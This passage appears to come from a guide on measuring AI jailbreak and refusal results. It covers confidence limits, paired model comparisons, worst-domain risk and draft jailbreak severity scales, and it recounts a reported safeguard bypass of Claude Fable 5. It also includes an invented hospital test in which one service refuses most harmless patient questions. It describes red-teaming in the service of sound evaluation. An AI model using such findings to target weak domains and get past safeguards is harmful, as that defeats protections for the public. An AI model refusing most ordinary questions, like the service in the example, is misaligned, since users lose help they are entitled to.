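The limit also applies only to the population of attacks the tester sampled from. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports 1,500 attacks that yielded no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The limit of about 3 in 1,000 given earlier comes from the 1,000 random ones. An expert chose the other 500 rather than sampling them at random, so adding them doesn't lower the limit to 2 in 1,000. They are still useful evidence, since they show that the attacks one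 skilled person chose failed.

A zero for refusals needs the same caution. GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 scenarios, but if those were a random sample of similar tasks, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 21%. (The 3/*n* rule gives 23%, since it is slightly too high for small samples.)

Zero recorded successes is even weaker evidence if the judge misses real ones. If the judge catches only three-quarters of them, an upper limit of 1% on the success rate becomes about 1.3%. If nobody knows how well the judge recognises harmful answers from this particular model, the tester should read a sample of the answers before reporting any limit.

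### Comparing models on the same requests

When two models face the same requests, the tester should compare their results request by request. Suppose that out of 200 requests, model A gives harmful answers to 30 and model B to 18, for pass rates of 85% and 91%. If the tester treats these results as two separate samples, the 6-point difference has a margin of error of slightly more than 6 points, so it could be due to chance.

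The individual results may show more. The requests on which both models failed, or both held, don't help to separate them. Only the requests on which they differed do:

| Invented case | Both failed | Only A failed | Only B failed | Chance of so uneven a split if the models were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much overlap | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Little overlap | 4 | 26 | 14 | 8% |

The totals are 30 and 18 in both cases. If the overlap is large, B resisted the attack on nearly every request where the models differed, which is strong evidence that it is safer on requests like these. The evidence is much weaker if the overlap is small, because the models then fail on different requests. A published table of averages doesn't show which case applies, so testers should also publish the counts of requests on which the models differed. They can usually do this without releasing the requests.

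#### The average and the worst domain

Two models with the same average pass rate can present quite different risks. One might pass 95% of requests in each of four domains, while another passes 100% in three and 80% in the fourth. If each domain has the same number of requests, both average 95%, but an attacker interested only in the fourth domain would succeed four times as often with the second model.

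Safety training can create such differences. In the safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that templates needed about five times as much computation to succeed on half the harassment requests as on half the cybercrime requests. They suspect the training data is the reason, citing a study in which some kinds of harm had more than three times as many safety examples as others. They also report that safety training made some domains easier to exploit for a given amount of computation. The paper's text and a figure caption both list cybercrime and illegal activities among these domains, but the text adds chemical and biological weapons, while the caption adds misinformation instead.

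In a small test, the domain with the lowest pass rate may be lowest only by chance. Suppose a model truly passes 90% of requests in each of ten domains, and the test has 20 requests per domain. There is a 76% chance that at least one domain will show a pass rate of 80% or lower. The tester should confirm an apparent weakness with new requests from that domain before reporting it, because rerunning the old ones would repeat some of the same bad luck.

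A hospital whose visitors might ask about any of the topics can reasonably use an average weighted by how often they ask about each one. A government worried about one kind of weapon needs the result for that weapon. It may also need the result for the model on the market with the weakest safeguards, because an attacker refused by one model can take the same request to another, as FAR.AI points out in its announcement.

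### Why a rate does not show severity

An attack success rate counts every success equally, whether the answer repeats a public web page or gives an expert new information. After FAR.AI published its July results, Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that they weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. Google had an obvious interest in saying so, and FAR.AI had already restricted its test to requests about weapons and serious cyberattacks. Still, Shah is right that jailbreaks differ in severity, and a dispute the month before had shown why that matters.

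#### The Fable 5 dispute

The dispute that led to the export controls on Claude Fable 5 began on 11 June 2026, two days after the model's release. Amazon told US officials that it had bypassed the model's safeguards, and at least five other companies called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Users had lost access by the following night. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

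Nobody disputed that Amazon's method had worked, but people disagreed about how much it mattered. According to International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide Just 72 Hours After Becoming*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Amazon had found a narrow bypass and not a full jailbreak. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the same software vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a vulnerability, every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

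A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that officials would not have acted if it had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system normally ask.

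Anthropic had much to gain from calling the bypass minor, and it gave Moussouris the report. But other researchers could check the claim about weaker models by running the same prompts on them, so it is stronger than a general assurance. The claim doesn't show what the method might have produced with harder targets. A technique that gets past a filter once may lead to a more dangerous one, so testers should try it on more serious requests before rating it.

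Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the method more than 99% of the time, but the filter also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. A test that measured only the pass rate would have shown only the improvement.

#### Two draft rating scales

Anthropic's draft scale, published after the dispute, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the four factors described earlier. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor may raise that level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but may not lower it.

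The Frontier Model Forum released its own preliminary version in November 2026. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* uses nearly the same four factors. Each factor gets a score from 0 to 3, and the scores combine into a rating from low to critical, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

| Factor | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
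|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing tools offer | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs large spending, special access or infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

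Capability gain limits the overall rating in both directions, so a well-known, easy jailbreak that offers nothing new can't rate as critical. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that ordinary security procedures should deal with it.

If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, Amazon's method would score zero for capability gain under both drafts. Anthropic wrote one draft and belongs to the group that wrote the other, so it would help if assessors from outside the industry applied them. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. Until it has results, testers who use the draft should have at least two people rate each jailbreak separately and report any disagreement.

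Both scales measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. This helps in deciding what to fix first, but it complicates comparisons between years. When a capable open-weight model carries out offensive tasks without refusing, a jailbreak that gets a closed model to do the same tasks adds less capability. The jailbreak's rating can fall even though the closed model's safeguards are no better. A severity rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used as the baseline.

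The drafts cover only cyberattacks. For its own test, the hospital could ask a pharmacist or another expert whether each harmful answer goes beyond what a patient could find in a leaflet or a quick web search.

### A filled-in report

Suppose the hospital adds a second closed service to its comparison. The figures below are invented. The test uses 200 harmful requests (80 on self-harm, 70 on prescription drugs and 50 on private information) and 100 harmless questions from patients. People have checked every answer counted as harmful.

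| Measure | Open model, with the hospital's filters | Closed service 1 | Closed service 2 | What the row justifies saying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Recorded files on the hospital's server | Public service, two weeks in November | Public service, same two weeks | "These results apply to these set-ups on these dates." |
| Plain requests, one answer each: harmful | 3 of 200 | 2 of 200 | 0 of 200 | "All three rarely help with undisguised requests, and the test can't rank them on this." |
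| Ten copied jailbreaks, one answer each: requests broken | 10 of 200 | 12 of 200 | 1 of 200 | "Service 2 withstood copied jailbreaks best. The other two were about equal." |
| The same jailbreaks, ten answers each: requests broken | 34 of 200 | 15 of 200 | 2 of 200 | "The open model is the weakest against a visitor who keeps trying." |
| Worst domain with ten answers each | Drugs, 24 of 70 | Private information, 9 of 50 | Drugs, 2 of 70 | "The open model needs better protection on drugs, and service 1 on private information." |
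| Broken requests on which an expert found help beyond a leaflet or quick search | 5 of 34 | 9 of 15 | 0 of 2 | "The open model failed more often, but the test doesn't show that it gave serious help more often." |
| Harmless questions answered | 92 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 41 of 100 | "Service 2 refuses most ordinary questions, so its low failure count may reflect general caution." |
| Correct among those answered | 76% | 88% | 88% | "Lack of medical knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the passes." |
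| Attacks that change the weights | Not run | Not possible for visitors | Not possible for visitors | "The test says nothing about someone who downloads and alters the open model." |

The table gives each count with its total so that readers can work out the uncertainty. The difference between nine serious failures and five, for example, is too small to rank service 1 below the open model. Service 2 helped with none of the plain requests, but the true rate at which it helps with them could still be up to about 1.5%.

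If the hospital had published only the pass rate with ten answers per jailbreak, it would have reported 83% for the open model, 92.5% for service 1 and 99% for service 2. Its managers would probably have bought service 2, which refuses 59% of patients' ordinary questions.
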